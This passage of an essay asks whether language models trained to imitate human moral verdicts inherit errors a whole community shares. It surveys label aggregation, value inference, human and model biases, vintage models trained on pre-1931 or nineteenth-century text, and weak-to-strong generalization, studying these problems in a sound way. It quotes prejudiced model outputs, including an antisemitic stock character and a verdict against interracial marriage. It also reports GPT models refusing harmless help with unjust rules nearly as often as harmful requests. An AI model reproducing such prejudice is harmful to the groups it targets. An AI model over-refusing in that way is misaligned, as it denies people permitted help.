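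The other assumption is that raters are independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. A shared prejudice violates it. In the thousand-case example, any two raters agree on 58% of cases, and the equations estimate each rater's accuracy at 70%, but it is really 66%. The program's estimated answers are the majority's. If 71 of the 101 raters choose a verdict, the estimated odds that it is correct are more than a quadrillion to one, even when those 71 people are expressing a prejudice.

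The method also penalises raters who do not share the prejudice. Suppose one rater is right 70% of the time, both on the 100 cases that concern the minority group and on the other 900. The estimated answers to those 100 cases are wrong, so she matches them only 30% of the time, and her estimated accuracy over all 1,000 cases is 66%. The prejudiced raters are right 66% of the time, but their estimated accuracy is 70%. The program would therefore give her less weight than anyone else on the panel, although she is the most accurate rater.

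In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method works well where errors are mostly independent, which is why people who collect labels have used it for decades.

### Contradictions and surprising votes

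Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so contradictions can't reveal the error. Of the claims that two models both accepted, 8% to 37% were false, depending on which of three sets the claims came from, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

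Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the same answers can identify these consistent mistakes without extra assumptions. Swapping which statement in a pair counts as true turns a shared success into a shared mistake without changing any recorded answer. The researchers could partly predict which agreed answers were false from the models' internal activity, but only with programs trained on claims already known to be true or false.

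The same limit applies to moral verdicts. If raters say that a landlord must rent to anyone who can pay, and also that he may turn away a Roma family that can pay, a learner can tell from the contradiction that one of these judgments is wrong, but not which one. If they say instead that he must rent to anyone who can pay except Roma people, their judgments are still prejudiced but no longer contradict each other.

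A cleverer method also asks people to predict how others will answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes an algorithm of this kind by Prelec and colleagues, which selects the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. Most of them expect nearly everyone to agree. The 35% who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they know how common the mistake is. If people predict on average that only 15% will say no, the algorithm correctly selects "no", because 35% said it.

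*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports that, under its assumptions, surprisingly popular (SP) voting will find the correct answer in a large enough group even when only a minority knows it. A wrong majority therefore doesn't always win. Datasets that contain only verdicts, such as Delphi's, lack the predictions about other people's answers that SP voting needs, but developers could collect them.

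Whether the method would work for morality depends on why a minority view is more common than people expect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) assumes that people base both their answers and their predictions on private information that depends on which answer is true. Someone who knows about Harrisburg has such information. But suppose 30% of a town's residents privately approve of discrimination against a minority and hide it, so people predict, on average, that only 10% approve. In an anonymous poll, approval would be surprisingly popular, and the algorithm would select it as correct, even though the residents' secrecy has nothing to do with whether discrimination is right.

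### Separating people's values from their mistakes

A learner that tries to infer people's underlying values, instead of copying their verdicts, cannot work out from behaviour alone what they would say if they made no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour π and includes all the person's biases and errors. Thus *p*(*R*) = π. An observer knows π and wants to find *R*.

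Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour. More observation does not help, because they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the person's values are still undetermined.

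Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks Bob's hand is probably weaker, given the cards on the table. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. The two explanations give her opposite goals but predict the same move. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help people decide between the explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets her behaviour is already making many assumptions about how people think.

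When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the values and the planner. They show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do, and does so perfectly.

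They also conjecture that a reasonable account of human values and biases would be much longer than these absurd ones, but this is the weaker part of their case. Human values may be complicated and still be part of the shortest explanation of human behaviour, just as the laws of physics take pages to write down but are far shorter than a list of everything that happens. If so, simplicity might rule out many absurd explanations.

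Even without the conjecture, any explanation that fits a person's behaviour has a counterpart in which all their values are reversed and a planner always aims for the opposite of those reversed values. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the description is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't reliably separate a person's values from their exact opposites. This resembles the second solution to the equations for three raters, in which everybody is usually wrong.

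Prejudice is a more realistic case. Suppose raters apply the same rule to everyone, except that they judge Roma people more harshly. On one explanation, they value equal treatment and have a bias against Roma people. On another, they value equal treatment for everyone except Roma people, and have no bias. Both explanations contain one general rule and one exception, so they are about equally simple, and they predict the same verdicts. But a machine that corrected the raters' mistakes would treat Roma people fairly if it accepted the first explanation and unfairly if it accepted the second.

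### Assumptions that would break the tie

A learner needs normative assumptions to choose between such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They connect this need to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Rawls made assumptions of this kind when he set aside judgments that people make in anger or for their own gain. Delphi's developers made one when they counted every denial of a human right as an error, whoever denied it. A learner could also assume that a verdict is mistaken if it rests on a factual error, or that people's views after reflection deserve more weight than their first reactions.

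A few such assumptions could settle many cases. Suppose a developer specifies that a verdict is biased if changing only the ethnicity of the person involved would change the verdict. A program can then find biased verdicts by changing that detail. In the thousand-case example, this could pick out the 100 cases that could not be identified from the votes.

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's motives and errors, and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. A language model could learn what these assumptions are, because people write about them at length. For example, it would learn that people commonly think fear and self-interest lead to bad judgment.

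From this the model would learn what people count as a mistake, and a community can be wrong about that too. Gentlemen who thought it shameful to refuse a duel could have dismissed an opponent of duelling as a coward whose fear had distorted his judgment. Fear is usually a good reason to discount a judgment, but in this case the frightened man was right. Anyone who builds an assumption about what counts as a mistake into a model therefore needs a reason to believe it beyond the fact that most people do.

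## Do trained models reproduce errors that a whole community shares?

Researchers can't find an error that most raters share by counting votes, but they can look for such errors where they have another reason to think people are wrong. For example, some moral judgments change with things nobody would defend as relevant, such as the order of two questions. Researchers can also look at old books and newspapers, which contain prejudices that far fewer people defend today.

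### Order and wording effects in people

Philosophers often compare two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. A bystander can turn a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it kills one person, or push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Most people judge pushing to be worse. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied the order. People judged turning the switch more harshly if they had just read about the footbridge, and the effect was about as large among philosophers as among everyone else. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so a bias about cases can spread to the principles people draw from them.

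In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Philosophers still showed the effect, even those who called themselves experts on the issue. These philosophers were the kind of careful judges, with nothing to gain, whom Rawls expected to avoid most distortions.

People's judgments also depend on how a question is worded. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% chose it when it was described as certain to leave 400 dead. Training on these answers would reward a model for copying the inconsistency.

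Developers can largely remove an order effect by showing one order to half of the raters and the reverse order to the other half, so that the two biases cancel. If every rater sees the same order, they are all biased in the same direction, which produces a shared error. Wording is harder to balance, because every case needs some description and often only one is available.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

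In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models have biases of this sort. They compared models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, asking the models either to give advice or to answer as a participant would. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the other dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would bring better consequences. People tend to prefer inaction in such cases, which is called omission bias, and the models preferred it more strongly.

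A second study, with just under 500 people, found the same preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their decision. The human participants did not have this bias, so the models cannot simply have copied it from people like them.

Later studies found similar biases in other models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the second asks whether to stop the friend, who will otherwise do it. Answering "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Across eight models, the share of scenarios in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models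 did so less often. For example, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it was not especially consistent either, since it chose to act in both versions 23% of the time.

These rates overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was 30% for the selected scenarios and about 17% for a random sample of all the scenarios they wrote. It is also debatable whether a preference for inaction is an error. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who corrects such biases must first choose which ones to keep. The preference is harder to defend when a model advises against arranging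 an operation but would let the same operation go ahead if it were already scheduled.

Models are also sensitive to details of format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, rephrasing the question moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers by 0.91 when its extended reasoning was off. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a bias towards the last option accounted for the other 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such bias, but a test with neutral labels found a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed.

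When Huang let the models write their decisions in ordinary prose, those decisions agreed well with their ratings of the same options. Much of the yes-or-no bias therefore comes from the form of the question and is little evidence of the moral views a model has learned from people.

The preference for inaction is a better candidate for a shared error, since people have it too. But Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. A stronger test of imitation would use models without that training.

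### Models trained only on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen past date. Such models are the nearest thing to a controlled test of the comparison between grammar and morality, because the same training run, without raters or labelled acts, teaches the model both a period's grammar and what people then wrote about women, foreigners and criminals.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest vintage models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation, but on the modern web. The two models perform similarly on tests of basic language understanding. Talkie does worse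 on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap.

Each twin has learned the English of its own corpus. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on texts from 1831 to 1930, including questions with a missing phrase or sentence. Talkie gave the period author's own words the highest probability on 39.5% of these questions, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. Modern models often give a higher probability to an answer in modern style.

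The clearest published examples of prejudice come from Polish. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models, with 47 to 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918. The two larger ones write grammatical Polish of the period and reproduce its unsettled spelling. Some newspapers printed *komisya* ("commission") and others *komisja*, until new rules in 1918 made the second form standard. The largest model used the newer type of spelling 27% of the time, compared with 33% in period texts kept out of its training. Two modern Polish models used it more than 95% of the time.

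Kocur then prompted the models with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The middle-sized model continued with a stock character of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model produced something like a demographic report with invented numbers. The report listed 700,000 foreign Jews in Galicia and, a few lines later, 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

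That prompt invites prejudice, so Kocur also tried neutral openings. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations, 320 mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced. Only one person made these judgments, and the sample is so small that the upper end of the margin of error is seven times the lower end. Five modern language models assessed a similar set and rated between 6% and 40% of the passages as prejudiced. The study shows that the models can reproduce the period's antisemitism, but not how often they do.

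The spelling *komisya* and the slander about the tavern-keeper came from the same training, and both are faithful to the corpus. The spelling was correct in a newspaper of 1905 because Polish writers and readers accepted it. Many of them also accepted the slander, but that did not make it true or fair.

Other vintage models provide less evidence about morality. Luo and colleagues trained their 7.24-billion-parameter 1913 model on 54 billion tokens. It does about as well as the largest version of GPT-2 on a set of difficult school science questions, but their main tests cover language and historical knowledge, not prejudice. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report in *TIMECAPSULE* that a model trained on English from 1800 to 1875 preserves the period's prejudices about empire and gender and represents "progress" and "dominion" as closely related. They consider this a strength, because a historian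 of empire needs an accurate record of what Victorians wrote. A prejudiced output can be correct for that purpose, because the target is the Victorians' own opinion.

### Predicting a 1930 model's moral verdicts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared moral verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. They took twelve questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as the death penalty, contraception and married women's paid work, and rewrote each as an unfinished sentence for the models to complete with a verdict and a reason. Because a model's answers vary, they drew 25 completions per sentence and gave priority to the most common verdict.

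The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. In Talkie's completions, hitting a misbehaving child was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". These completions are as grammatical as GPT-5.5's writing.

The researchers then asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict four verdicts, with reasons, from one of the two models. Participants had up to three attempts at each and received a score after every attempt. Their best attempts averaged 4.27 out of 5 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, so with some feedback they could predict the older outlook nearly as well as the modern one. Before and after the task, participants also rated how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, on a seven-point scale.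 The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted talkie's verdicts, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's.

The figure of ten out of twelve should be read with some caution. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, so the models would probably disagree less on randomly selected ones. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early trials, so the researchers had to restrict it to two options. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and training as well as in the date of its text, and the researchers note that talkie's modern twin would be a closer comparison.

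It is also uncertain whether talkie's verdicts match what people believed in 1930, when no comparable polls existed. The researchers compared eight of the verdicts with the oldest Gallup results they could find, from 1936 or later, and five matched the majority view. Random guessing would do at least as well more than a third of the time.

### Biased archives and leaks of later text

Vintage models learn from what people published and libraries preserved, which does not represent the whole population. About four fifths of the text in the Polish corpus comes from one library in Kraków. In the corpus that Grigorian and Yaghoobian used, "he", "him" and "his" outnumber "she" and "her" by five to one. A model trained on such text learns the written language of educated people, which is a real variety of the language. It also learns their moral opinions, but a prejudice found in print may have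 been weaker or stronger among people who never published.

Later text also leaks into the training data. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced what their model had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalogue that gave every volume in a long series the date of the first. They warn that later social values could have leaked in too, and would be harder to detect than later events.

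To teach the chat version of talkie to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways. The leaks and the modern judge would most likely pull the model towards present-day values, so they are poor explanations for its verdict on interracial marriage. They may even hide some of the difference between the periods.

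### Do these errors depend on today's standards?

Most readers will agree that talkie is wrong about interracial marriage, but the argument doesn't depend on people today being right. If two communities give contradictory answers to the same moral question, at least one of them is wrong, unless what is right depends on the community, as relativists hold. So at least one model is mistaken on each of the ten questions where talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides. Together they make at least ten mistakes, so one of them must be wrong on at least five of the twelve questions.

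Some of these contradictions may be only apparent. The survey question about married women's work dates from 1936, when jobs were scarce. Someone could think that taking a second wage was inconsiderate then and is harmless now. But even one real contradiction shows that a model can learn something false about morality by imitating people faithfully.

People also criticised these views at the time. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because everyone had seen them only in a subordinate position. In an 1882 pamphlet, the Polish novelist Eliza Orzeszkowa objected to condemning Jews as a people for the faults of some. Neither argument relies on twenty-first-century values. Mill's opponents accepted that a claim about human nature needs evidence, and he pointed out that they had none.

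A period's ideals can also conflict with its prejudices. Some participants who questioned talkie noticed that its answers endorsed equality in general but treated particular groups unequally. A reader in 1930 could have noticed the same inconsistency in the books and newspapers of the day.

Old corpora include the critics as well as the people they criticised. Underwood and colleagues give an example from colonial India, where a government commission of 1882 credited the British official Thomas Macaulay with turning education there towards English. In 1922 the Indian historian Baman Das Basu replied that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay wrote on the subject. Training gives such critics influence in proportion to how much text they left, regardless of how good their reasons were.

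Models trained on present-day text can also reproduce shared errors. GPT-5.5 may be the one that is wrong on some of the ten questions, and on others that nobody has thought to ask. One participant who used talkie wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

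## Does learning moral argument, and not only verdicts, escape the problem?

Delphi's moral training consisted of verdicts, but a general language model's corpus also contains the arguments people use to change one another's verdicts. It includes apologies, letters to editors, philosophy papers, court dissents and abolitionist pamphlets. A model trained on this might learn how people find mistakes in moral opinions, and then find mistakes that most of its community has made. This is the hardest to answer of the replies a defender of imitation could give.

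### How the reply works

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech in 1852 that shows what such a model could learn. Defenders of slavery treated enslaved people as property, like cattle. Douglass pointed out that Virginia also punished them for dozens of crimes, and that no state passes criminal laws for cattle. The slaveholders' own laws therefore treated enslaved people as responsible human beings. Douglass found something his opponents already accepted and showed that it conflicted with their verdict. Anyone who understands this method can apply it to other subjects.

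A defender of imitation can build on such examples in four steps:

1. A general corpus records how people criticise and revise moral judgments, as well as the judgments themselves.
2. To predict this text well, a model must learn which considerations count for or against an act and what makes an objection succeed.
3. People have used the same methods to correct errors that most of those around them shared.
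4. So a model that has learned these methods can apply them to its own community's verdicts and correct some of those too.

A defender who makes this argument gives up the premise that moral judgment is like grammar. Nobody argues English speakers out of saying "the keys are", whereas abolitionists did argue people out of defending slavery. The defender still relies on imitation, but the model now imitates the practice of giving and answering reasons. The results about voting no longer apply directly, because a learner that has the reasons as well as the votes might be able to tell a shared prejudice from a shared insight, which it could not do from votes alone.

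A model that learns an argument can also take it further than the person who made it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the United States Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway carriages by race. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, argued that the law should not rank citizens by race. In the same opinion, he described the Chinese, without objecting, as a race so different that the country refused them citizenship. A model that merely imitated Harlan would reproduce both passages, but one that had learned to extend his reasoning could use it to criticise the second.

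### Ratings of AI moral advice

Many people already think highly of the moral reasoning that language models produce. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on several measures, including intelligence and trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice at least as highly as that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist.

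Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 received one of Appiah's replies as a style guide. The raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 academics and clergy. Their ratings of usefulness, on a seven-point scale, did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah. Raters who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, though there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

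These raters judged whole answers, reasons included, so the studies test more than Delphi's scores did. But approval still measures agreement, and a reader with a prejudice will tend to approve of advice that reflects it. If white Americans in 1896 had compared Harlan's dissent with the majority opinion in *Plessy*, most would probably have preferred the majority's.

People's approval of an argument also depends on things unrelated to its quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers largely to how they were written. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test*, people were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. The answer's length and typing errors also affected their agreement.

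### Finding what matters in a case

A more demanding test is whether a model can pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and a group of ordinary people the same 12 published vignettes. Each had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human participants on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, and the researchers' estimates imply that its answer would beat the human one in about 58% of comparisons.

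Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features of these stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against the human answer fell from 53% to 41%. Published vignettes evidently make the task easier for a model, because their writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter.

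The experiment was small, and the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers also took part in the second round and did no better than other people on any task. Perhaps they are no better at such cases, but the assessors were members of the public and may not have recognised better reasoning.

Newer models seem much harder to distract. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 generated cases. They added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories, and compared the meaning of the models' lists of relevant features with and without these additions. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated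 cases. A much smaller model often scored close to 0.61.

The result does not show that the models identified the right features. A model that always left out harm to a despised minority would also be stable. A stable list of considerations does not guarantee a stable verdict either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional stories of the same kind shifted models' moral judgments by 30% or more in some cases. The two studies measured different things, and a model could list the same considerations with and without the story but weigh them differently.

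*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) provides the best evidence that models learn moral considerations from text. It uses MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers had earned only about 60–75% of the available marks, but when Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write such lists themselves, the lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. In a sample of 100 cases, lists from eleven models contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers' lists did.

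Even Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' points. These considerations may be so common in ordinary text that a small model can learn them, or the automated judge may have matched points too loosely. Either way, a list of considerations does not settle which of them should prevail. Harlan and his colleagues could have agreed that *Plessy* involved public order, the powers of the states and equal citizenship, and still have voted as they did.

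### Reasons that do not support the verdict

A model could also learn to write convincing moral arguments without using them to reach its verdicts. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it. Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that good moral performance means giving appropriate answers, while moral competence means basing them on the considerations that matter. He does not believe current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might.

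Haas and colleagues propose tests that a model could not pass by remembering what people have written. Some use cases so unusual that the corpus is unlikely to contain an answer, such as an artificial insemination that makes a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. Others change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should not change its answer if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

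Such tests are overdue, because none of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict. Among them, 68 asked models for verdicts, 33 asked for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

Other work suggests that the reasons a model gives for a verdict can differ from what produced it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) of more than 50 models and 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties and rights when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. If a model gives different reasons for the same kind of decision depending on when it is asked for them, at least some of those reasons probably did not produce the decision.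 People also often defend a conclusion with reasons they thought of later.

Models also seem to rely on similar text in their training data. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the match between human and model ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied between models. None of this proves that models cannot use moral arguments to correct a verdict, but a fluent argument is weak evidence that a model has done so.

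### Learning more than the teacher knows

Suppose a model has learned good moral reasoning from its corpus, and developers then train it on verdicts from raters who are sometimes wrong. Research on weak-to-strong generalization suggests that the model may still judge better than the raters. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to prepare for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes, and the larger model usually outperformed the small one.

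*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that is right 60% of the time and a teacher that is right 70% of the time. After learning from the teacher's labels, the student may be right 75% of the time. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge. The student already has knowledge that the teacher lacks, and it learns from the labels how to apply that knowledge to the task. Prior knowledge may not always be necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that a student starting from random parameters can surpass its teacher without receiving the true labels.

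Whether the student surpasses the teacher depends partly on how easily it can predict the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The student could learn what is actually right, or it could learn what this teacher would say. If the mistakes are random, nothing predicts them, so the student does best by learning what is right and treating the labels as 90% reliable. Its average penalty is then

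−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.33

But if all 100 mistakes follow from one prejudice that the student has already learned about, the student can predict every label, and its penalty can fall almost to zero. Enough training will then favour the teacher's opinion over the right answer. For this reason, Burns and colleagues studied how students imitate a supervisor's mistakes. They found that changing the training objective to encourage the student to keep its own confident answers improved results on most tasks.

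Moral prejudices are among the easiest mistakes for a language model to predict, because its corpus is full of them. For weak-to-strong generalization to work in morality, the model must be able to distinguish what is right from what people usually call right, and the raters' verdicts or the training method must lead it to answer with what is right. This could happen where most verdicts are sound and the mistakes are scattered, but it is much less likely where the raters all make the same familiar mistake.

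Burns and colleagues could tell that the larger model had surpassed its teacher because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model on moral verdicts has no such answers, so when the model disagrees with the raters, the developer can't tell whether it judged the case better than they did or got it wrong. The difficulty will grow if Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is right that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them.

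### Good and bad arguments in the same corpus

Defenders of slavery wrote pamphlets too. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh argued that slaves were better cared for than factory workers in the North. A model that learns to predict text must be able to continue Fitzhugh's argument as well as Douglass's. In effect, it estimates who is likely to be writing and continues as that author would:

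P(text | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(text | prompt, author)

The sum weights each possible author by how likely that person is to have written the prompt, regardless of whether their arguments are sound. Training rewards accurate prediction of a bad argument as much as of a good one. So a model can learn how to correct a moral error and how to defend one without learning which it should do.

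Defenders of the reply can answer that good arguments are consistent with one another and with the facts, while bad ones fail in many ways, and that the corpus often includes rebuttals to the bad ones. These regularities might help a model represent the difference between good and bad arguments, much as models do with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks models clearly gain some deep moral understanding from predicting text. But in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he also asks why they learn good moral reasoning from data that contain so much bad reasoning, and leaves the question open.

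Asking a current model about slavery would not settle the matter, because almost everyone who writes about slavery today condemns it. A model that understood nothing of Douglass's argument would condemn it too. Talkie is a better test. Its pre-1931 corpus very probably includes Douglass's speeches and Harlan's dissent, yet its verdict on interracial marriage was still "unsuccessful".

The test is not quite fair, because talkie only had to finish a sentence. A fairer test would have a vintage model state the objections to its verdict, answer them and then judge the case again. If its verdicts regularly moved towards positions that became common only later, and arguments like Fitzhugh's did not shift them just as readily, that would be good evidence for the reply.

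Predicting text also does not seem to give a model one settled moral outlook. Lazar describes an experiment with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They wrote sets of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the last. A set might begin with a charity feeding ten families and end with it feeding thousands. They repeatedly asked models to choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the outcome improves. The best chatbots scored 70% to 80% for coherence, while GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the extra training that produces a chatbot, scored 10%.

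The later training therefore appears to play a large part in selecting and stabilising a point of view. But developers and raters decide which answers that training rewards, so their judgment again determines which arguments prevail. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and raises the question of whether the developers' own ethical judgments were responsible.

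The extra training can also hinder the correction of norms. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests nearly as often as they refused harmful ones, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar attributes the refusals to training rather than a lack of ability. If so, a model may have learned every argument for defying an unjust rule and still refuse to help someone defy it.

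Lazar and his colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about most difficult moral questions, so a model should give good reasons for a verdict within a socially acceptable range rather than find the one correct answer. This standard is sensible for many everyday disputes, but it offers little protection against errors that a whole society shares. In 1700, most Europeans would have put the immediate abolition of slavery outside the acceptable range.

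### People learn from the same mixture

A defender of imitation can reply that human beings also learn morality from a mixture of good and bad arguments. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston, South Carolina, surrounded by defences of slavery, and both became abolitionists. If they could learn what was right without being told which arguments were good, it seems unfair to say that a machine could not.

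This reply refutes the strongest form of scepticism, which holds that bad arguments in a corpus make moral learning impossible. If they did, people could not learn morality either. The reply also shows that critics must not demand from a machine proof that no human could supply.

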